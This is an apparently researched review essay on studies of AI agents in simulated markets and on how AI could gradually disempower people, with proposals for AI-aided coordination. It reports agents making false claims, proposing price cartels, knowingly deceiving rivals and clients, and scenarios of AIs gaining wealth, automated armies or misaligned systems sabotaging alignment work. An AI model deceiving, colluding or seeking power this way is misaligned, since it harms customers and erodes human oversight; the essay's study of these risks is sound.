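Models can mislead others without being trained to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 runs of the simulation Vending-Bench Arena. In each run, AI agents (usually four) operate rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email the others. The agents are told to make a profit but are given no rules about honesty.

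Across 13 leading models, the agents sent 2,583 emails to competitors. An AI judge classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Two AI judges from other companies classed 11.5 and 10.4 per cent as misaligned. Every run included at least one such email.

In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a group of operators charging $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water, because low prices were cutting into everyone's profits. The sellers had the same problem as the fish farmers, and Claude proposed the same solution, an agreement, but this one would have made customers pay more. About a fifth of the misaligned emails were attempts at collusion. An agent that proposes a cartel may be serving its owner faithfully, so better alignment with owners wouldn't necessarily prevent collusion.

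About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and many of those may have been careless. The sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims. None confirmed an intention to deceive, but such summaries can leave things out. The reasoning behind 69 other emails that had looked innocent showed the agent knowingly misrepresenting something. Excluding false claims without confirmed intent lowers the misaligned share to 7.5 per cent, and excluding all false claims lowers it to 4.4 per cent.

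Misconduct also seemed to spread between agents. If a competitor had recently sent an agent a misaligned email, the odds that the agent's next email to that competitor would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. Agents short of stock also misbehaved more, though this link weakened when other judges did the classifying. More capable models behaved neither better nor worse than weaker ones.

Li and colleagues also compared the profits of 12 of the models when run alone and among competitors. Average profit fell from $3,076 alone to $1,447 with competitors, and nine of the 12 earned less. The comparison does not measure honesty, because an agent running the only business has no rivals to email. The same models might make just as many false claims to suppliers or customers without competition.

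### Learning to win contracts

The lying looks more deliberate in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents bid for contracts. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither meets both terms. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders write. It also plays an auditor, who knows the facts and counts the lies. After a contest, a bidding agent reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions.

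The six models had no instruction for or against deception. They lied at least once in 84 to 94 per cent of contests before any rewriting, and in 90 to 98 per cent after one round of rewriting. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing a lie rose from 64 to 78 per cent. In their written reflections, some agents openly chose to deceive.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents evolve, but their set-up makes that result hard to avoid. Neither website bidder could honestly give the client what it wanted, and the client never found out whether the winner had lied. The win rates are also puzzling, because before the rewriting neither bidder won more than 12 per cent of the single-round contests, although the client was told to name one of them the winner.

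The researchers also told some agents to win without lying, warning that getting caught would ruin their reputation. These agents often won too, and Gemini won every time. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per contest from Gemini and Kimi, compared with fewer than four, spread over more turns, when agents reflected without guidance. The experiment shows that asking agents to be honest can fail, but it had too few honest bidders to show how well they would do.

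### Price wars and fake sellers

Competition between AI agents can cause harm even when none of them lies. In the simulated market of *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five AI-run firms sell an identical product that costs them $1 a unit, and buyers choose the cheapest firm they can see. When each buyer compared three firms, 13 of 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt across three simulated years, as did 10 of 15 run by GPT 5.4. They kept undercutting one another until they were selling at a loss. Buyers gained only briefly, because the survivors then charged more than three times the cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their prices settled at a little under twice the cost.

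Karten and colleagues tried telling some firms never to sell below cost, whatever their rivals did. When each buyer saw only one firm, instructing three of the five firms was enough to keep bankruptcies to 20 per cent or less. When buyers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed even if all five had the instruction. Better-informed buyers made the market less stable, which counts against the hope that AI shopping assistants will improve markets by comparing more prices.

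Researchers also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Karten and colleagues treat firms that hold prices up as a stabilising influence, but in the vending-machine study, an email proposing the same thing counts as misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the price war but had the highest rate of misaligned emails among the models running vending machines, at 38 per cent, and collusion accounted for a large part of that. The ranking is rough because some models sent few emails. The same reluctance to undercut a rival may have produced both results.

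*Agent Bazaar* also tests how buyers handle fraud in a second market. Twelve sellers offer used cars, but one swindler secretly controls several of them and advertises wrecks as good cars. When a fake seller's rating falls too low, the swindler closes the account and opens another with a fresh rating. The swindler took less than 5 per cent of the revenue with three fake sellers and 10 to 17 per cent with nine. Buyers avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten a round with three fakes to six with nine, as buyers passed on more of the suspicious listings.

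Telling buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and the seller's rating cut the swindler's share of revenue by about 30 per cent. Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, with nine billion parameters, to resist both kinds of failure. When the model acted as a seller, the market became more stable, and 68 per cent of the ordinary firms competing alongside it survived, compared with none before the training. It improved less as a buyer, detecting 92 per cent of fake sellers, up from 88 per cent. The other agents did not adapt to the model during training, whereas a real swindler would keep changing tactics.

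### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

A shopping platform usually can't check whether a product is organic or waterproof, but it can see complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a reputation system that relies only on those complaints. In their simulation, merchants see some of a product's true features and write a listing for it. Even when told to be honest, merchants under pressure to beat rivals invented 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added. Rewording the instruction helped only when the new version warned of lost ratings and sales, and then mainly with two of the four models tested.

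After each round of sales, the platform lowers a merchant's reputation by this amount:

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*D* is the share of buyers who complain, and *τ* is the threshold below which the platform ignores complaints. In the simulation, about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The threshold is 7.5 per cent, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing. The merchant's reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, *c* sets the general severity of the penalty, and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants. With *λ* at 3.6, a merchant with 17.5 per cent complaints loses 0.1*c* if its reputation is 0 and 0.46*c* if it is 1. The harsher penalty compensates for buyers scrutinising trusted merchants less and so catching fewer of their lies. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of that effect rather than measuring it.

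Honest merchants kept all their sales under this system, but lost 4 to 11 per cent under other penalties. Buyers were better off because merchants with poor ratings sold less. But the penalty alone barely changed how much merchants lied. They lied less only when the researchers also gave them a short note each time their rating fell. The note suggested that they reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales, without mentioning honesty. When merchants kept the lesson in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, they went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

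That note has to run inside the merchant's own software, which a platform may not control. Owners have a reason to install it if their AI keeps losing sales, but not if they are getting away with lies. Yang and colleagues calculate that a merchant with a perfectly optimised strategy could stay just under the complaint threshold and still mislead 2.3 per cent of buyers, or 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The system fails entirely when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones. This could be common for claims such as "organic" or "clinically tested", because most buyers will never discover the truth.

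Each merchant in this experiment also kept the same identity throughout, whereas the used-car swindler would have opened a new account. A platform could make that harder by charging a deposit or tying accounts to a legally registered company, but the experiment didn't test either measure. It also didn't test what happens when merchants collude.

### Competition, the reward or weak training for honesty

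We can't tell from these simulations how often AI sellers will lie in real markets. Real customers return goods, warn their friends and sue, and American law already bans deceptive sales practices. But real companies can also train larger models for longer, on millions of actual sales. Simulations are more useful for showing that something can happen and for finding safeguards that fail even in simple conditions. As El and Zou point out, the simulations will also become more realistic if AI assistants do more of people's shopping, because the real buyers will then be language models too.

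El and Zou blame market competition for the harm they found, but their experiment can't separate the effects of competition from those of training. The trained models competed only against their own alternative drafts, and a monopolist could train an AI on clicks in much the same way. Training another model on randomly chosen drafts would show how much harm comes from further training of any kind. Training one only on winning drafts that passed a fact-check would show how much persuasiveness a model loses by being honest.

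The best evidence that competition matters in itself comes from Yang and colleagues. Without any extra training, their merchants made up almost nothing when they sold something distinctive, and far more when many of them listed the same products.

Competition need not reward lying if the measure of success takes lying into account. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proves that deception is every seller's best strategy in its simulated market when reputation is the only safeguard. Buyers who expect deception stop buying anything advertised as high quality, so honest sellers of good products lose sales too. An AI seller trained on purchases, like a feed algorithm that ranks posts by engagement, learns from choices people make before they know whether they will regret them.

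Training for honesty also makes a difference. The AI sellers in that market lied less than the proof predicts for purely self-interested sellers, presumably because their developers had trained them to be truthful. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), further training towards honesty made a model lie less often. A short course of reinforcement learning made no clear difference, whether it rewarded the model's own attempts for business results or for honesty. Competition doesn't make every model equally dishonest. Among the vending-machine agents, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38 per cent, and differed more between models from the same company than between companies.

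Changing the reward looks most promising, because the reward determines whether competition favours lies. A company could train its AI on sales minus returns and complaints, which would at least discourage the lies that customers discover. OpenAI has a stricter rule for elections. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through its public service, OpenAI blocked the election task but allowed training for sales and social media. A campaign can still train a freely available model such as Llama on its own computers, where that rule doesn't apply.

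## What keeps economies and states serving people once AI can do the work?

A company can change what it rewards its AI seller for, but nobody sets the reward for a whole economy or a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because neither could run without people, a dependence that AI could end.

People influence economies and states partly on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, going to court or going on strike. They also influence them by being useful. Alexander's coffee plantation has to offer jobs that people will take, and a government that needs engineers has to build schools, whether or not anybody in charge cares about engineers. Kulveit's team think this second kind of influence is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

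If AI systems learn to do people's jobs better and more cheaply, a hospital that keeps its nurses would fall behind cheaper rivals, and a government that waits for human officials would fall behind faster governments. People would also have less deliberate influence over employers and markets, because a strike costs an employer nothing if machines can do the work, and people without wages have less to spend. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

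Work could stop reflecting human values well before people lose their jobs. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users in real conversations, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Work could stop reflecting human values at that stage if the humans in those teams approve whatever the AI proposes.

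The argument also assumes that today's systems respond to people well enough that people can correct them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions this. If these systems are less responsive than that, people have less influence to lose but also fewer ways to defend it.

### Wages, spending and ownership

Workers earn about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up nearly 70 per cent. The figures overlap because people spend most of what they earn. Kulveit's team use them to show how heavily the economy depends on people as both workers and customers. Without wages, customers would need another source of income.

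Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, which is 100. The economy then grows a hundredfold, but the human share falls to 5 per cent. People now receive 500, five times as much as before, but they have little say in what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment. If the AI-run part of the economy also bids up the price of land and energy tenfold, people can afford only half as much of either as they could originally. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need to live.

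David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a long and comfortable period before land or energy runs short. He compares what might follow to a property tax that pushes an elderly couple out of a large house so that a young family can use it.

Work might not disappear so completely. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib point out that people could earn high wages even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power stayed scarce. Suppose the computing power needed to run a reception desk for an hour could earn $100 if it were used to design drugs instead. A company would then save money by hiring a human receptionist for less than $100 an hour. But if computing power became so plentiful that the same amount would earn only 50 cents elsewhere, nobody would pay a receptionist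 more than that. Duvenaud adds that even very low-paid workers can be more trouble than they are worth. For example, few businesses would want to employ 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if wages vanish, profits would still go to people, because people own the companies and the machines. Competition may force owners to let AI make every business decision, but it gives them no reason to let AI keep the profits. People would then remain the main customers, so their tastes would still determine which goods, books and films were worth making. If AIs did begin to earn their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people.

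Davidson has found a real gap, because Kulveit's team explain why people might stop earning but say much less about how AI would come to own anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one way this could happen. The owner of a successful AI-run company might choose to pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If paid AIs worked better, competition would spread the practice. But an AI whose only goals are its owner's has no use for a salary, so this path requires AIs with goals of their own. This supports the critics who think humanity as a whole would lose control only if alignment failed.

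If AIs own even a small share of wealth, that share can grow. Suppose they hold 1 per cent of all wealth, and both they and people earn a return of 10 per cent a year. If AIs reinvest all their returns and people spend half of theirs, AI wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 5, and AIs own half of everything after about 99 years. A 50 per cent tax on the AIs' returns would stop their share from growing, because both kinds of wealth would then grow at the same rate.

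Duvenaud doubts that legal ownership would protect people for so long. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the wealth it created went to other people. But the aristocrats fell behind because they didn't own the factories. People with shares in AI companies would own the modern equivalent of those factories, so the comparison fits people who own a house but no shares much better than it fits investors.

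### States that stop needing taxpayers and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war shaped the states of Europe. Rulers needed taxes and soldiers, and the subjects who supplied them could demand something in return, such as a say in parliament. Kulveit and colleagues expect this bargain to weaken, because a government that raises most of its money from AI companies and uses machines as clerks, police and soldiers needs little from its citizens.

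Human soldiers also restrain governments because they can refuse orders. Anyone planning a coup today has to win over many of them. Duvenaud points out that an automated army might obey whoever had administrator access.

The closest thing to a test comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income from a resource such as oil instead of on their citizens' work. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those exporting more oil between 1971 and 1997 tended to be more authoritarian. But oil exporters also differ from other countries in many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

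Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where well-connected people hold comfortable jobs that the crown prince can take away, with Norway, where an elected government shares out the oil wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, which is encouraging for countries that still hold free elections when AI takes over most work. But Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their example can't show how a democracy would treat citizens it didn't need.

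Goldstein and Salib think oil is the wrong comparison. The economist Hazem Beblawi used the term "rentier state" for governments that live on money from abroad, which only a few of their people help to earn. AI taxes would come from businesses at home, whose owners could refuse to pay or threaten to switch off the machines, much as workers can strike today. This gives the owners power over the government, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone else any. The government would depend on most families if they owned shares in AI, but on only five companies if those companies owned it all.

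Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would itself spread ownership, and that elections protect even people who own nothing. A dictator with $100 billion who needs the loyalty of a thousand generals and officials can give each of them $100 million. With the same money, a democratic leader who needs ten million votes could give each supporter only $10,000, and will usually do better by spending it on roads and schools that everyone can use. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the voters have jobs. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect somebody who promised to seize it or tax it heavily.

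That protection lasts only while elections decide who governs, and it has a drawback. Goldstein and Salib accept that seizing a company's AI would slow growth, which could put a country behind rivals that left their companies alone. Heavy taxes have a similar problem, because companies can move profits abroad. The global minimum tax of 15 per cent limits how far countries can undercut one another, but if almost all income became profit, a tax at that rate would raise only about 15 per cent of GDP, a quarter of the share that American workers now earn.

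*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It urges governments to pass such laws early, while they still depend on their citizens enough to want to.

### Did competition between states produce democracy?

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Freedom, property rights and education made countries richer and stronger, so competition spread them. He takes an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating older kinds of army, and muskets required better-trained men. The elites disliked the change but had to accept it. Duvenaud thinks competition could push states the other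 way if AI makes educated citizens unnecessary.

The example supports only half of the claim. Prussia taught its people to read and shoot without letting them govern. It had no constitution until 1848, and from 1849 until 1918 its voting system gave rich taxpayers far more influence than poor ones. The Soviet Union also needed educated workers and soldiers, but never let them choose their government. Slaves had no political power even though their owners depended entirely on them. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them alive and perhaps to train them, but they gain political power only if they can also refuse to cooperate.

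People don't always have to be economically useful to be treated well, and the right to vote can do a lot to protect those who aren't. Most pensioners don't work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because pensioners vote and other voters expect to grow old. But pensioners are safer than a wholly unemployed population would be, because the workers who pay for pensions still have some leverage over the government.

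The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy by the threat of revolution, in a model that Goldstein and Salib set out. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 40 a year to the poor. The rich offer them 60 not to revolt in years when a revolt is likely, but only one year in five is like that, so the poor can expect an average of 12 a year and would rather revolt. If the rich instead give them the vote, the promise of future payments becomes believable because the vote is hard to take back. If the poor then vote for taxes worth 45 to them every year, they do better than by revolting, and the rich avoid a revolution.

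On this account, automated police could endanger democracy even while people still had jobs, because a government that no longer feared revolt could break its promise. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology might instead strengthen citizens, for example by making powerful weapons cheaper. They may be right, but a country where anyone can build a terrible weapon would be dangerous in other ways. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AIs with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth, which would put pressure on rulers but might not help people.

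Duvenaud expects mass unemployment to make governments less tolerant as well. If people's only income were a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, the main way to get richer would be to campaign for a bigger share, and people would have plenty of time to do it. A government facing constant protest might restrict it, particularly if it no longer needed people to travel freely to work. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wasn't sure that rivalry between countries would be strong enough to force a democratic leader to do this.

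Researchers have begun to model this question. Duvenaud described two papers from a conference he helped organise. In one model, competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare, while in the other, two rival powers can both keep spending a lot on it. The result seems to depend on what the modeller assumes about the rivalry.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three things that could each in principle stop competition from deciding such matters: a world government, strong agreements between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. A country that is hard to conquer can grow more slowly than its rivals and still be safe for a time. Suppose it spends heavily on its citizens and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival that starts at the same size grows by 20. After ten years the rival is 2.4 times as large. If an attacker needs three times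 the defender's resources, the slower country is safe for about twelve and a half years. Lasting safety would require growth rates to converge or defence to take far fewer resources.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their governments even though most would presumably object and try to prevent it. People normally use one system to repair another, they say, but AI could weaken all of them at once. Workers who are losing their jobs can vote for protection, but their government may depend on taxes from AI companies and fear falling behind other countries. The companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Citizens can try to organise, but AI may be choosing what they read, and the government may be using it to watch them. They can boycott a company only if they have money to spend elsewhere.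 People might recover from any one of these losses, but each makes the others harder to reverse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also fight back against technology that threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects people who live off AI to form one political bloc and people who have lost their work to it to form an opposing one. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has strong protections for workers and China keeps tight control over its companies.

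Resistance seems likely, but his examples suggest that it works best while people are still needed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The writers were able to win limits on how studios could use AI because the studios needed scripts. Differences between countries could also help or hurt. Some countries might keep people in charge and give others a model to copy, but selection also requires variation, and those countries could fall behind if keeping people in charge slowed their growth.

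Davidson instead thinks the slowness of the process means most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them. That would be sensible if people kept their power to respond. On Kulveit's account, that power shrinks as the evidence grows, so a union or an electorate might be least able to act by the time it best understands its position. Duvenaud calls advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, though whether people would get honest advice and follow it is a separate dispute.

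### Powerful owners or nobody in control

The least convincing part of the case made by Kulveit's team is that everyone could lose control, including the rich and powerful. Davidson asks how, in practice, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose it. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful AI whether their current course will ruin them. They also have strong reasons to reach an agreement, since they are few, deal with one another repeatedly and don't want to be powerless. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

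He also tried to construct the most plausible version of the opposing story. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds of others adapt it for customers. The AIs spend part of their effort on goals nobody else values, though they don't seek power. People who tolerate this get more done, and come to believe that the AIs deserve the resources or that the distant future doesn't matter. More cautious people use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. Most customers choose AIs that play the problem down.

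Davidson found this argument more persuasive than he had expected. But the argument depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. He thinks those systems might well solve the problem, or else be so badly misaligned that they sabotage the work, which would be a more familiar kind of disaster.

Duvenaud is less concerned about whether humans or machines end up in charge. He would fear a human dictator who didn't need any citizens more than a machine government that needed them. For most people, being at the mercy of a few owners might be little better than being at the mercy of machines. But the remedies differ. Spreading ownership, breaking up companies and guarding against coups could stop a small group from taking over, but they would do much less about a race that the owners themselves wanted to leave and couldn't.

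### Measuring lost influence

Handing a decision to AI doesn't always reduce human influence. Davidson argues that a competent, aligned AI could give people more control over what happens to them, and Duvenaud agrees that a good future would probably leave most decisions to AI, provided that people who thought carefully about the results would approve. So we can't tell whether people are losing power just by counting the decisions AI makes.

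Many of the available numbers have this weakness. Kulveit's team proposed tracking AI's share of GDP, among other things, and a public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and government. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who all use AI to write their code. They may have less control over their work, or they may just be getting more of it done. Interviewing them would help show which. For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index that includes the share of social time people spend with other people instead of AI.

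In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report published by the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) advise organisations to track how many humans belong to their decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If a committee of nine has five human members and five votes decide, the humans can pass a motion without any AI's support. If AI agents take over even one of those five seats, the humans can no longer pass anything alone.

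Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether people could take decision-making back from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent, rather than temporary, only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. A hospital might keep the legal right to stop using AI to read scans, but that right is of little use once nobody on the staff can read them. The hospital could test this by switching the system off for a day and seeing which decisions its doctors can still make.

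## How could aligned AI advisers help people escape these traps?

To escape a trap, people have to notice it, find a deal that suits them, commit to it, verify that everyone is keeping it, and enforce it against anyone who isn't. An aligned AI adviser could help with each step, but advice alone won't help Alexander's fish farmers, who already understand their problem. As long as no agreement is available, a faithful adviser will still tell each owner to switch the filter off.

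### Noticing the trap

Other traps are harder for the people in them to recognize. Most of the TikTok users in the campus experiment would have paid for everyone to leave the app, but a student couldn't have learned that by watching classmates use it.

Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, has described tools that might help. Its *Design sketches* (2026) include a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn this into several questions precise enough to check later, look up how often similar things have happened, and give probabilities. A second tool would run hundreds of simulated futures, with AI playing the main actors and a "game master" judging the consequences, and report which choices mattered most. A government thinking of cutting its corporate tax could use it to see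 how its neighbours might respond. A third tool would take any public statement and work out from open sources what its author stood to gain.

If many people see the same analysis, they also learn that the others have seen it. That matters because few people will join an agreement unless they expect others to join too.

Forecasting should improve fastest, because developers can score each prediction once the answer is known. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a biased game master would distort every simulation. Organisations also hide the most information where outside analysis would be most useful. If better foresight needs more computing power, rich users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Better awareness can also start a race, since a government can use the same adviser that warns it about tax competition to estimate how much profit a tax cut would attract.

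### Finding a deal

The British economist Ronald Coase argued that people who harm one another could often settle the matter by bargaining. The Coase theorem, which grew out of his work, holds that if bargaining costs nothing and legal rights are clear, the parties will agree on the outcome worth most to them in total. Who starts with the rights affects who pays, but not which outcome they agree on. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly and treated the theorem as a benchmark.

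In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that AI could make bargaining very easy. Everyone would have an agent that could use their preferences to negotiate with millions of others. In one example, a delivery truck's route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent sets a high price for exposure to diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route.

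Suppose using the street saves the delivery company $4, and the residents would accept the fumes for $3 between them. The company might pay them $3.50, leaving each side 50 cents better off. On days when the child is at home, the family alone wants $6, so the truck takes the longer route. If the company had a right to use the street, the residents would have to pay it at least $4 to stay away, and they would do so only when the child was at home. The truck takes the same route on the same days under either rule, but the residents are poorer under the second. Such bargains don't happen at present because arranging one would cost far more than the few dollars at stake.

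Krier's agents could waive their charges to clear the road for a neighbour in labour who needed to reach hospital. But one reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that much of this world is already possible and that people hate it. People may resent being asked to put a price on a quiet street, even if an AI agent negotiates for them.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It points out that transaction costs consist largely of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance, all of which AI agents might do very cheaply. An agent can negotiate with many landlords at once, and start a year and a half before its user needs a summer rental. It could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant, for example, may not dare to ask about maternity leave in case the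 employer draws conclusions. If both sides agree beforehand that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, the employer can't infer anything about the applicant from the fact that her agent asked.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. When applying for a job with AI takes almost no effort, employers receive too many applications, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* argues more generally that agents bargaining on a huge scale create coordination problems of their own. Platforms may respond by charging for each message or post, deliberately restoring some of the deterrent that AI had removed.

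Some deals fail because exploring them would mean giving away secrets. Cryptographers have a partial solution called secure multi-party computation, which can, for example, let three colleagues find out who earns the most without revealing anyone's salary. But *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* argues that this technique is designed for well-defined calculations and can't handle the reasoning a real negotiation needs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that rivals could instead send AI delegates that know their secrets, let them negotiate in private, and have them report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. Both sides would still have to trust whoever ran the computers.

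### Committing to the deal

Suppose the advisers on the lake draw up an enforceable contract that requires every owner to run a filter, and that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign. If one refuses, everybody goes back to polluting. An owner who expects the others to sign gets $700 a month by signing and nothing by refusing. The adviser that recommended switching the filter off now recommends signing, though its owner's wishes haven't changed.

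The contract also gives every owner a veto to sell. The other 999 would gain $700 each a month, so the last to sign could demand almost $699,300 a month from them. If several owners try this, the deal may collapse. Refusing may not be risky, because the others can write a new contract without the owner who refuses. If Mike expects them to do that, he gains by refusing, since the new contract would leave him better off than they are, as in Alexander's story. The all-or-nothing clause therefore works only if the others can bind themselves never to make the second contract. They might do this by giving control of the filters to software that they can't reprogram, but they would then be stuck without a deal if an owner refused out of spite or forgot to sign.

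A contract that needs only 990 signatures is harder to block, because 11 owners would have to refuse. But its members earn $690 a month and the ten outsiders earn $990, so every owner would rather be an outsider. The members could change that by denying outsiders something worth more than the $299 they gain by staying out, such as the use of a shared hatchery. The ozone treaty did something similar by cutting outsiders off from trade. If the members have nothing to withhold, they need a government, because a private contract can't bind people who haven't signed it.

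Contracts usually rely on courts, but no court can reliably force countries to keep a promise. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a way to make promises without a court, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before it acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting raises a player's score by 1 point and lowers the opponent's by 2. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect.

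Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

Programs that require an exact match are fragile, since a single stray character would make them defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs can cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a logical system can prove that "a proof of this statement would make it true",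 then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate, since each cooperates when it finds proof that the other will. So the proof exists, and the programs find it if they search long enough.

For programs that are hard to analyse, such as large AI models, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers having each program simulate its opponent. If both did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. The chain eventually stops if each program occasionally cooperates without running a simulation.

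Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that the "programs" could also be company bylaws or constitutions. They caution that a pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, so the players have to settle on a better pair. They also caution that the theory assumes each side can read the other's whole program, when in practice it may only be able to ask some questions. In their simulations of players with partial information, cooperation increased as the players could see more.

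An AI's promise binds its owner only if the AI controls what the promise covers and the owner can't overrule it. On the lake, the other owners couldn't rely on what they read in Steve's software if Steve could switch off the filter by hand.

### Verifying and enforcing it

Two companies may want to check that they are both keeping an agreement without showing each other their files. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* propose that they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor would read everything and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then tell both companies what it had found and whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and its operators would delete the data. If this worked, AI developers could show that they were keeping to a slowdown without revealing how they train their models.

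In the lake example, better checking would let the owners enforce the contract with a smaller fine. If they catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990 to outweigh the $299 gained by switching off a filter, and a small farm might not be able to afford a deposit large enough to cover it. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of about $333 is enough.

Someone must also decide whether Steve broke the contract. Forethought imagines clauses that send disputes to an AI arbitrator, which would gather records, interview both sides, explain its decision and release money from a deposit. A losing owner could pay a small fee for a fuller AI review, or more for human auditors, and could finally go to court. Today a dispute over a small agreement can cost more than the whole deal, so cheap arbitration would make such agreements worth signing.

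Forethought admits that much of this is beyond current systems. An auditor would need to recognise convincing fake records from a company. An arbitrator can check a bank transfer more easily than a claim that the filter broke down in a storm. People also won't stake much on an AI judge until they have good reason to think it neutral. Forethought therefore suggests starting with low-stakes or purely digital disputes, and running AI arbitrators alongside human ones to compare their decisions.

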